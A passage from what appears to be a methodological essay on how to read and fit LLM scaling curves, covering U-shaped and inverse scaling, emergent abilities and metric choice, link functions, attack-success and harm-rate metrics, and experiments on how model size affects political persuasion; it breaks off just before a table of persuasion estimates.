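On this count, six tasks are U-shaped, four still show inverse scaling and one improves with scale. The 540B model does better than the 1B model on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, and worse on the other four.

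The labels are also imprecise. NeQA is labeled U-shaped although its accuracy first rises, and Prompt Injection is labeled inverse scaling although its loss improves at the largest model size. Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression also rise slightly at the end, but by less than sampling error.

Each of the six U-shaped trends depends on a single model at one end of the range. NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs turn upward only at 540B. The other three tasks reach their lowest point at 8B, so without the 1B model, performance on them would simply improve with scale. The 1B model is a poor point of comparison because it trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three models trained on 780 billion.

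Results from other model families make the evidence for Hindsight Neglect much stronger. Accuracy falls steeply in the DeepMind and Anthropic models, and OpenAI reported that it fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before reaching 100% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues attribute the U-shaped curves to distractor tasks, which are easier tasks that resemble the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is to judge the bet by its outcome. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized model does the distractor and scores below chance, and a large model does the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits the four curves that begin near 50%, but Modus Tollens begins at 100% and Resisting Correction at 93%, so guessing cannot explain the smallest models' scores on those two tasks.

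The prompt also affects the shape of the scaling curve. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, the curves for all four inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on Into the Unknown rose throughout as scale increased, from 47.4% to 83.4%.

The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-4, from 2023. McKenzie and colleagues report that it was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on Memo Trap. They had no compute figure for GPT-4, so its scores can't be plotted against compute. The scores are also a dated guide to 2026 models, which may have been trained on the published prize datasets.

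### Negation as two trends combined

NeQA shows most clearly how a U might arise. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, expanded the dataset and tested 17 models from four families on 100 of its two-choice questions. They drew these from questions whose original versions, without the negation, larger models clearly answer better. For GPT-3, accuracy in percent depended on the prompt as follows:

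| Prompt | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 54 | 54 | 36 | 33 |
| With a hint that negation reverses the answer | 55 | 47 | 35 | 51 |
| With three examples reasoned step by step | 48 | 48 | 53 | 65 |

The same four models thus show inverse, U-shaped and positive scaling. Switching model families also changed the shape of the trend. When the prompt contained only the question, scores for OpenAI's post-trained versions of GPT-3 fell to 31% and then recovered to 56% and 71%. The last two versions differ in their training, and OpenAI did not disclose their sizes, so the recovery may have little to do with scale.

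Some of the other U-shaped trends are too shallow to trust. The Jurassic family scored 52, 39 and 45% at its three sizes when the prompt included examples without reasoning. Cohere's four models scored 40, 39, 44 and 43% with the hint. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone could produce either upturn.

Zhang and colleagues explain the shapes by splitting the task in two. Let t₁ be the model's accuracy on the original questions and s the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the original. They estimate s from a separate test of whether the model can tell the two apart. Accuracy on the negated questions is then

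t = t₁s + (1 − t₁)(1 − s)

A model succeeds if it knows the original answer and reverses it, or if it gets the original wrong and fails to reverse it. Suppose that both skills improve with scale, but t₁ rises steadily while s stays near zero and then climbs steeply. At t₁ = 0.5 and s = 0, accuracy is 50%. At t₁ = 0.75 and s = 0.1, it falls to 30%, because the model knows more answers but rarely reverses them. At t₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.7, it is back up to 66%.

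The measured values fit this account only roughly. When the largest GPT-3 model was given only the question, t₁ was 0.76 and s was 0.06. The formula then gives 27%, but the observed value was 33%. For the post-trained version, the formula gives 14%, but the observed value was 31%. Zhang and colleagues say they intend the formula to explain the direction of trends, not to predict scores.

They also ran a small experiment on what changes the scale at which a trend turns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences and varied the share that contained a negation. With 0.01% negated sentences, accuracy on negated test sentences fell as model size increased. With 0.1% the trend was U-shaped, and with 1% accuracy rose. When they trained for three passes over the data instead of one, the 0.01% trend became U-shaped and the 0.1% trend became a rise. The scale at which a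 trend turns can therefore depend on the training data and the length of training, so it may differ in another model family.

An average score can also hide opposite trends in different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into ten groups by difficulty. Across 56 models, as compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out among smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat before it climbed.

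Some of this contrast may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo ranked them by the average score of the models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The hard group therefore contains questions on which those models happened to do badly. Larger models, whose scores were not used in the ranking, would tend to do better on these questions even without a real upward turn.

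### Testing for a U

If scale has no effect and the scores come in random order, the middle of three sizes will score lowest one time in three. With four sizes, 6 of the 24 possible orders (one in four) fall and then rise. With eight sizes, only 0.3% do. A U-shaped trend across three or four models is therefore weak evidence by itself that scale has an effect.

If we ignore the labels, performance strictly falls and then rises on seven of the eleven PaLM tasks, while random ordering would produce this pattern on fewer than three, on average. If the tasks were independent, the probability of a count that high would be less than 1%. But the same four models were used for all eleven, so the tasks are not independent. Performance improves between 62B and 540B on ten of them, and any peculiarity of the 540B model other than its size could have contributed to all ten improvements.

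Analysts often test for a U-shaped trend by adding a squared term to a regression on the logarithm of scale. A significant squared term is evidence that the trend bends, but not that it reverses direction. For example, suppose five models range from 100 million to 1 trillion parameters, each ten times the size of the last, and have accuracies of 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5%. Accuracy never rises, yet the squared term is significant (p = 0.02), and the fitted parabola turns upward at about 380 billion parameters, inside the range of the data. This happens because every parabola has a turning point, and one that opens upward can fit the flattening only if its lowest point is nearby.

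Uri Simonsohn proposed a stricter test in *Two Lines* (2018). The analyst divides the horizontal axis at a breakpoint and fits a straight line on each side. The test finds a U only if the left slope is significantly negative and the right slope is significantly positive. To choose the breakpoint, the analyst fits a smooth curve, marks the nearly flat stretch around its lowest point, and places the break within that stretch so that the line with weaker evidence gets more observations. In the example of the five falling scores, both lines slope downward wherever the break is, so the test finds no U.

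The two lines have four coefficients, a level and a slope for each. They would fit the results from four PaLM models perfectly, leaving no degrees of freedom to estimate the noise. Anthropic's eight model sizes would leave four, which is still few.

The slope of a fitted smooth allows a similar check. The analyst computes the slope and its interval along the axis, then looks for a stretch where the whole interval is below zero, followed by one where it is all above zero. For the five models of the worked example (50, 44, 40, 46 and 55%), the curve at λ = 1 has a first step of −3.2 ± 3.8 points and a last step of +5.7 ± 3.8 points, assuming that sampling error is the only noise. The rise passes the check but the fall does not, so this fit does not establish a U shape. As with confidence bands, simultaneous intervals are safer, and the result still depends on λ.

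### Forecasting a turn

A smoother fitted before the upturn could not have predicted it. Beyond the largest model it is fitted to, a smoothing spline continues in a straight line, because curving there would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The first three PaLM models scored 40.8, 37.8 and 26.8% on Sig Figs. A smoothing spline through those scores, plotted against the logarithm of parameter count, predicts between 13 and 21% for the 540B model, depending on λ, but the model scored 59.9%.

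An uncertainty band helps only a little. Fitted to the first three scores of the worked example, the curve at λ = 1 reaches 30% at a trillion parameters. With sampling error alone, the curve's 95% interval there is 14 to 46%, which excludes the fifth model's score of 55%. Adding 4 points of between-model variation raises the noise in each score from 2.5 to 4.7 points and widens the interval proportionally. It then runs from about 0 to 61%, which includes the fifth score but rules out very little.

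Forecasting a reversal therefore requires assuming its shape. Wu and Lo fitted a parabola to the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy ones, choosing those degrees because they already expected those shapes. On three datasets, their forecasts matched the later rise in accuracy better than an S-shaped curve did. But they identified the start of the rise by eye from the full data and fitted their curves to the models up to that point, which is roughly where scores on the easy questions turn upward. A forecaster without data from the later models would not know the turn was near.

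Broken power laws are a more general attempt. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly into one curve:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, x is scale, and a is the limit that y approaches as scale grows. Without any breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant. Each break adds three constants: dᵢ sets its position, fᵢ sets its sharpness (smaller is sharper), and cᵢ sets the change in slope on logarithmic axes. If a is zero, the slope is −c₀ before the first break and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. If c₀ is negative and c₁ is positive and larger in magnitude, the error rate rises and then falls. The four older formulas that Caballero and colleagues compared it with cannot produce a curve that changes direction.

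They fitted each formula to smaller scales and scored its forecasts at larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best formula. Forecasts are the right test because a broken power law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve.

However, fitting the formula with one break means estimating six constants, and PaLM has only four sizes. A sharp break beyond the tested scales also barely affects the results within them. Suppose a break lies at ten times the scale of the largest tested model, with c₁ = 1, f₁ = 0.5 and a = 0. It lowers that model's error rate by a relative 0.5%, for example from 40% to 39.8%, which a 400-question test could not detect. A more gradual break, with f₁ = 1, would lower the error rate to about 36.4%, which a large panel might detect.

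Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the approach to several inputs at once, such as parameters, training data and training steps. The core of their formula is

b · ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(−cᵢ₀) · ∏ⱼ (1 + (∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ)/dⱼ)^(1/|fⱼ|))^(−fⱼ)

where i runs over the inputs and j over the breaks. Because the inputs multiply inside each break, the model size at which a trend bends can shift with the amount of training data. The full law combines several such terms. Some represent a single input that holds performance back, others set a limit on how bad performance can get, and others let performance worsen through overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate. It gave the best forecasts on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Its closest rivals were cut-down versions of itself.

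The 2026 paper also describes a limit on forecasting past a break. Caballero and colleagues fitted the law to a small network learning a parity puzzle, in which the answer depends on whether the sum of a few hidden bits is even or odd. Even when they simulated the fitted law without noise, the forecast was correct past a break only if the fitted points came close enough to the break. Each of their real measurements on the puzzle averaged more than 100 training runs, whereas PaLM has only one model per size.

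## Emergent abilities: bends produced by the metric

Some of the sharpest bends in published scaling curves belong to emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On a plot, such an ability has the same threshold shape as GPT-3's three-digit addition. A year later, three Stanford researchers replied that many of these bends come from the scoring rule. If they are right, an evaluator can create or remove a bend by rescoring the same model outputs.

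The 2022 survey collected dozens of cases. Arithmetic performance began to rise sharply at about 10²³ FLOP in Google's LaMDA, roughly five times the compute at which it did in GPT-3. In a case related to safety, DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance. Another case shows that a flat trend may not continue. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the changes they had suggested.

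### How an all-or-nothing score bends a trend

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), start from a model's average loss per token and suppose that it falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as the power law (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α). If the scoring rule demands that all L tokens of an answer be right, and errors are independent, accuracy is that probability raised to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens:

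| Probability that each token is right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose the rows are four models, each ten times the size of the one before. Accuracy per token rises by 10 points, then 5, then 4, so its trend flattens. The share of answers that are entirely correct rises by 24 points, then 25, then 31, so its trend steepens. A smoother would correctly show opposite bends for the two metrics, even though both are computed from the same outputs.

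Short tests make the bend look even sharper. A smaller model that gets each token right with probability 0.60 would get 0.6% of whole answers right. It would more likely than not score zero on a 100-question test, and the evaluator would need about 500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few answers, more of its answers are entirely right. In the extreme case, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 would get 90% of whole answers right instead of 35%, so all-or-nothing scoring would give the same result as per-token scoring.

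### The tests of the reply

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at large model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance.

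They could not query the other model families, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. They looked for jumps with an existing emergence score, which divides the difference between the best and worst result by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring model sizes. The score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. Results of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% from successively larger models give a score of 4, while 0, 0, 0, 8 and 80% give about 14. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities.

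This evidence is weaker than that from the arithmetic experiment. Scores stuck at zero have steps of zero, so the emergence score tends to be higher for metrics with a hard floor. The 92% would also be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because most jumps will appear on common metrics under any explanation. Chance may have contributed too, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump.

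Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where no one had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the curve stayed flat and then rose sharply. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced all the published ones, and the paper explicitly says that real emergence remains possible.

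### Objections

Wei and colleagues had already noted in their 2022 survey that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved at model sizes where the usual score did not. But they called the metric an incomplete explanation for the jumps, since jumps also appear in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps where errors could compound.

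In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that exact match is often what people want. For example, the answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. A smooth substitute would be valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also shows that the loss itself has a large kink on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

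Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the mechanism but argues that evaluators may have no way to measure the smooth quantity behind an abrupt rise. An athlete's jump height may grow steadily with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Real reasoning tasks often require many steps to go right in sequence, and before anyone has solved the task, nobody may know which steps to measure.

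The most direct experimental objection comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and plotted performance on 12 datasets against pretraining loss instead of model size. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the threshold, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

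They also tried the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, which did improve before the threshold. But a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an expected score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both are right a quarter of the time. This also weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, because part of that smooth improvement could have come from small models becoming less overconfident.

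Despite these objections, the choice of metric still explains the arithmetic cases, but some of the multiple-choice cases remain unresolved. In their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They ask for evidence of a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, which a curve fitted to benchmark scores cannot provide.

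### Floors, ceilings and link functions

Even without all-or-nothing scoring, a trend in percentages has to flatten near 0 and 100. Statisticians often describe such a trend by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. If an outcome gains one unit of log-odds with each tenfold increase in scale, the trend is straight in log-odds, but its percentages might run 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, which is a curve that bends twice.

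A GAM handles this through its link function. With the logit link the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f(log scale)

and the penalty applies to bending in f. A very large λ therefore gives a straight line in log-odds and an S-curve in percentages. When the software reports that f is straight, it means that an S-curve is enough. The analyst doesn't transform the scores themselves, which would fail for a model with 0 correct answers out of 100, whose log-odds are minus infinity. The software works with the counts and transforms only the expected value.

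The logit link assumes that the S-curve is symmetric, and all-or-nothing scoring breaks this assumption. Take ten-token answers again and let the loss per token halve with each tenfold increase in size:

| | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Whole answers right, p (%) | 0.03 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
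| Log-odds of p | −8.0 | −4.0 | −1.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| −log(−log p) | −2.08 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The percentages bend upward, the log-odds bend the other way, and the last row is exactly straight. That row uses the log-log link, which gives a straight line because −log p is ten times the loss, and the loss is a power law in size. Software that offers only the complementary log-log link gives the same curve if the analyst models the share of wrong answers. Under this formula, doubling the length of the answer shifts the curve right by a factor of ten on the logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Longer answers look more emergent because more of the tested models fall on the flat part of the curve.

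The usual link functions also set the floor at zero. On a four-option test the floor is 25%, and a curve rising from that floor bends even in log-odds. Scores of 26.3, 33.9, 62.5 and 91.1% have log-odds steps of 0.36, 1.18 and 1.81, which looks like acceleration. But if the evaluator writes the score as p = 0.25 + 0.75q and models q, the share of questions answered correctly without guessing, the steps in the log-odds of q are equal. Even with this correction, a score of 26.3% on 400 questions is indistinguishable from guessing, so the smoothing penalty determines the curve's shape near the floor. Wrong answer keys can likewise put the ceiling below 100%.

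The choice of link can create or remove a bend, so the evaluator should choose the link based on how the score works, before looking at the fit, and report whether the bend still appears with another reasonable link. Turning points remain under any link, as they do on a logarithmic axis, because every link is an increasing function.

### Harm rates and repeated attempts

Many safety metrics count events that exceed a cutoff. Suppose a grader rates how harmful each reply is, and the evaluator reports the share of replies rated above a cutoff. Suppose also that each model's ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the cutoff is 3 units above the smallest model's average. If each tenfold increase in scale raises the average by one unit, the share of harmful replies rises from 0.1% to 2.3%, then 15.9%, then 50%. The average rating shows the steady rise from the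 start, so it is worth reporting alongside the share. The rise in harmful replies is still real, and it matters to anyone exposed to them.

Some evaluators report whether an attack succeeds in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the reported rate is 1 − (1 − q)^k:

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
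|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 100.0% |

This rule has the opposite effect to requiring every token to be right, pushing results towards the ceiling. With 100 attempts, a model that resists 95% of individual attacks looks almost the same as one that resists 80%. A scaling trend between those two models would appear flat, and an evaluator might conclude that scale no longer mattered.

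The complementary log-log link, log(−log(1 − p)), turns the number of attempts, k, into a constant shift of log k, so tests with different numbers of attempts can share one curve. This works only if every prompt is equally vulnerable. Suppose half the prompts never succeed and the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% success within ten attempts, but the true figure is 45%. Detecting this error requires results for each prompt rather than just an overall rate.

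### How often downstream trends are simple

Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to a linear trend for 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. The tasks come from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had pretrained models of different sizes on several collections of text. A trend counted as linear if performance was close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and "breakthrough" scaling, without giving a numerical rule. An S-curve fits the breakthrough tasks better than a line does, so some of them might well be straight in log-odds. The 39% therefore depends on the scale used for performance as well as on the tasks.

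The plot also depends on the choice of horizontal axis, because loss is always measured on a particular text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models pretrained on C4 and on RedPajama, another text collection, followed the same curve on the common-sense test HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 loss to code loss reversed which models appeared better.

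They then compared ten tasks with results from a second project, which trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second. The two projects used different model architectures and question formats, and the first offered fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. For the same reason, a smoother would have fitted a flat line to those results.

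These results don't contradict Du and colleagues, who kept the training text fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. In a panel of public models from many developers, the pretraining data differs.

### Monotone curves and upper quantiles

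An analyst who believes that a trend can only rise may fit a curve that is constrained never to fall. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to estimate the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Their data cover six benchmarks and include about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and another 2,400 that they evaluated themselves. Most of the models are post-trained versions of a smaller number of base models, and the horizontal axis shows the base model's pretraining compute.

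The method fits the 98th percentile of the scores instead of the average. The maximum would have been too sensitive to outliers. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best with the same base scored 36%, a gap that may reflect training on the test. To fit the percentile, the method applies a penalty of 0.98 for each point by which a model's score lies above the curve and 0.02 for each point below it. About 2% of the models end up above the fitted curve.

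Their main curve is a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), with β ≥ 0

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L the ceiling, both estimated from the data. The more flexible alternative is an I-spline:

q(z) = σ(a₀ + Σⱼ wⱼIⱼ(z)), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Each Iⱼ is a smooth step that never decreases, so a sum of them with non-negative weights can't decrease either. Unlike the sigmoid, the sum can steepen or flatten anywhere.

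Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to the models of one period and tested it on those of the next, and did this three times. They also tried predicting with a single constant and with a separate constant for each range of compute. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. Fit error is the asymmetric loss multiplied by 1,000. Calibration error is the difference between the intended share of models below the curve, 98%, and the actual share.

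| Curve | Fit error, same period | Fit error, next period | Calibration error, next period (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.60 |
| Constant per compute range | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.81 |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.41 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.21 |

The I-spline's extra flexibility helped very little, which is evidence against a strong bend beyond the S-curve, at least on average across these benchmarks. The sigmoid's lead in calibration is only 0.2 points. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of models, because 633 of them across the four periods derive from Llama 3 8B and share a single compute value.

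Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model with a logit link, in which the log-odds of the 98th percentile depend on the logarithm of parameter count and a smooth curve of release date. By the latest period, the estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model was 94% on hard mathematics problems and 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Model size had a larger effect on the log-odds for mathematics (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47). But if the logarithm is natural, doubling the parameter count would add about 8 points on MMLU-Pro and only about 2 in mathematics, because the mathematics score is already near its ceiling.

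A non-decreasing monotone curve cannot show a decline. If larger models do worse throughout, the fitted curve is flat. The result is more misleading for a U-shaped trend. The five scores in the worked example were 50, 44, 40, 46 and 55%, and the closest non-decreasing sequence is 44.7, 44.7, 44.7, 46 and 55%. The fit replaces the dip with a flat stretch followed by a climb, which is the shape people call emergence. A trace of the dip remains in the residuals, which are +5.3, −0.7 and −4.7 for the first three models, so an evaluator who uses a monotone curve should check the residuals or also fit an unconstrained curve.

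The constraint is easier to defend for the best achievable score than for a typical one. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, while the upper edge of post-trained models' scores rose far more consistently. There is little reason to assume a direction for safety outcomes, given the declines that McKenzie and colleagues documented. An upper percentile can also hide declines in most models. If the safest 2% of models kept improving with scale while most of the others became easier to attack, a curve through the 98th percentile of attack resistance would still rise.

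## Political persuasion: a straight line tested against a smooth curve

Two large experiments measured how far language models of different sizes shift people's political opinions, and both tested whether the trend with model scale is curved. One added squared and cubed terms to a straight line, the other compared a straight line with a GAM, and the straight line was selected in both.

A model's score here is the difference in average opinion between people who saw its arguments and people who did not. The researchers assigned people to models at random, so each score estimates that model's causal effect. The trend across models is still observational because model size was not randomized.

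### Messages from 24 models

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier experiment. Each of 24 models wrote 30 messages of about 200 words, three on each of ten US policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Of the 25,982 US adults recruited, most read one message and a control group read none. Everyone then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100.

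Twenty-two of the models were open and came from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples, so that post-training would not vary with size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are undisclosed.

The analysis first estimates the effect of each message and then regresses these effects on the natural logarithm of parameter count. The regression is a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise estimates and allows messages, models and issues to differ for reasons other than size. Persuasive effect rises by 1.26 points per unit of the logarithm, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.87. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.3, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points. Among models of equal size, persuasive effect varies with a standard deviation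 of about 1 point.

The slope also varies by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87. On about two-thirds of similar issues, a tenfold increase in model size would add between 0.9 and 4.9 points. Differences between issues can hide bends, because if each issue had a threshold at a different model size, the average over ten issues would still rise gradually.

Neither a squared nor a cubed term significantly improved on the straight line's fit. The slope also persisted when the researchers allowed for differences between model families.

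### The same line on an ordinary axis

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the trend as one of "sharply diminishing returns". This is the same straight line plotted on an ordinary axis instead of a logarithmic one. Any trend with a steady gain per tenfold increase flattens when plotted this way. Here the gain per added billion parameters falls from 0.32 points between 1 and 10 billion to 0.032 points between 10 and 100 billion.

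The preprint concludes that frontier models are "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size, and that a ceiling is imminent. The line does not support this. It rises by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, which is half of the study's average effect of 5.8 points. Between 7 billion parameters and the 300 billion assumed for the two closed models, it rises by 4.7 points.

The evidence for a ceiling comes from direct comparisons, in which neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4-Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Either that model is unusually persuasive for its size, or the trend flattens on the logarithmic axis too. Such flattening would be a bend, but adding squared and cubed terms did not reveal one. The logarithmic law conflicts with an imminent ceiling because it predicts another 2.9 points for a model ten times larger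 than the largest in the study, whereas a ceiling would allow almost no gain.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They call frontier models "only slightly more persuasive" and say that further scaling "may not much increase" the effect of static messages.

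### Conversations and the GAM

The later experiment used conversations instead of messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each person in the treatment group discussed a political issue with a model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

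The scaling analysis covers seventeen models. The researchers tuned ten open models themselves, all on the same 100,000 general conversations. The other seven came with their developers' post-training, which varies and is mostly undisclosed.

The analysis has three steps. The first estimates each model's effect separately in each study by comparing the people who talked to it with the control group. This gives 22 estimates, because four models appear in more than one study. The estimates range from 1.2 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with standard errors from 0.26 to 0.69.

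The second step is a Bayesian meta-regression of these estimates on the base-10 logarithm of training compute. It accounts for the standard errors and lets the average effect differ between studies. The researchers fitted it twice, once with a straight line and once with a GAM.

The third step compares the two fits by leave-one-out cross-validation. Instead of averaging squared errors, it adds up the logarithm of the probability density that the fit gives to each left-out estimate. The total is the expected log predictive density (ELPD):

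ELPD = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all estimates except yᵢ)

A higher ELPD is better. The score depends on the stated uncertainty as well as the size of the error, so a wrong prediction lowers the score more when it is made with confidence. For example, if a fit predicts a model's effect with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 point, missing by 1.5 points instead of 0.5 lowers the ELPD by 1.

The supplement gives these results:

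| Models | Estimates | ELPD of line | ELPD of GAM | GAM minus line | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | −42.45 | −42.96 | −0.51 | 2.54 |
| Uniformly tuned | 12 | −18.58 | −16.09 | +2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer-tuned | 10 | −23.08 | −24.29 | −1.21 | 0.46 |

Hackenburg and colleagues preferred the line in all three cases because the GAM was never significantly better. The strength of the evidence for that choice varies widely across the three rows. For all models together, the difference is a fifth of its standard error, so the comparison provides almost no evidence either way. For developer-tuned models, the line outperforms the GAM by 2.6 standard errors.

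For uniformly tuned models, the GAM leads by 2.48, or 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. This lead means that the GAM gave the left-out results a joint density about 12 times as high as the line did. The supplement estimates that the GAM used 3.5 effective parameters, only slightly more than the line's 3.2. In the analysis of all models, the GAM used 7.1 and the line 3.5, but the extra flexibility did not improve predictions.

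The 2.48 warrants some caution. Its standard error is estimated from only 12 differences and treats them as independent, although the fits behind them share nearly all their data. The test is also slightly easier than one on unseen models, because two of the Llama models appear twice. When one of their results is left out, the fit still includes the other, and a flexible curve can follow it more closely than a line can. Leaving out all of a model's results at once would be stricter.

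### What the missing bend can bear

The pattern that the GAM may have detected is visible in the published estimates. The table lists the estimates for the ten uniformly tuned models from the first of the three studies. The last column compares each effect with the published line for this group, which rises by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute.

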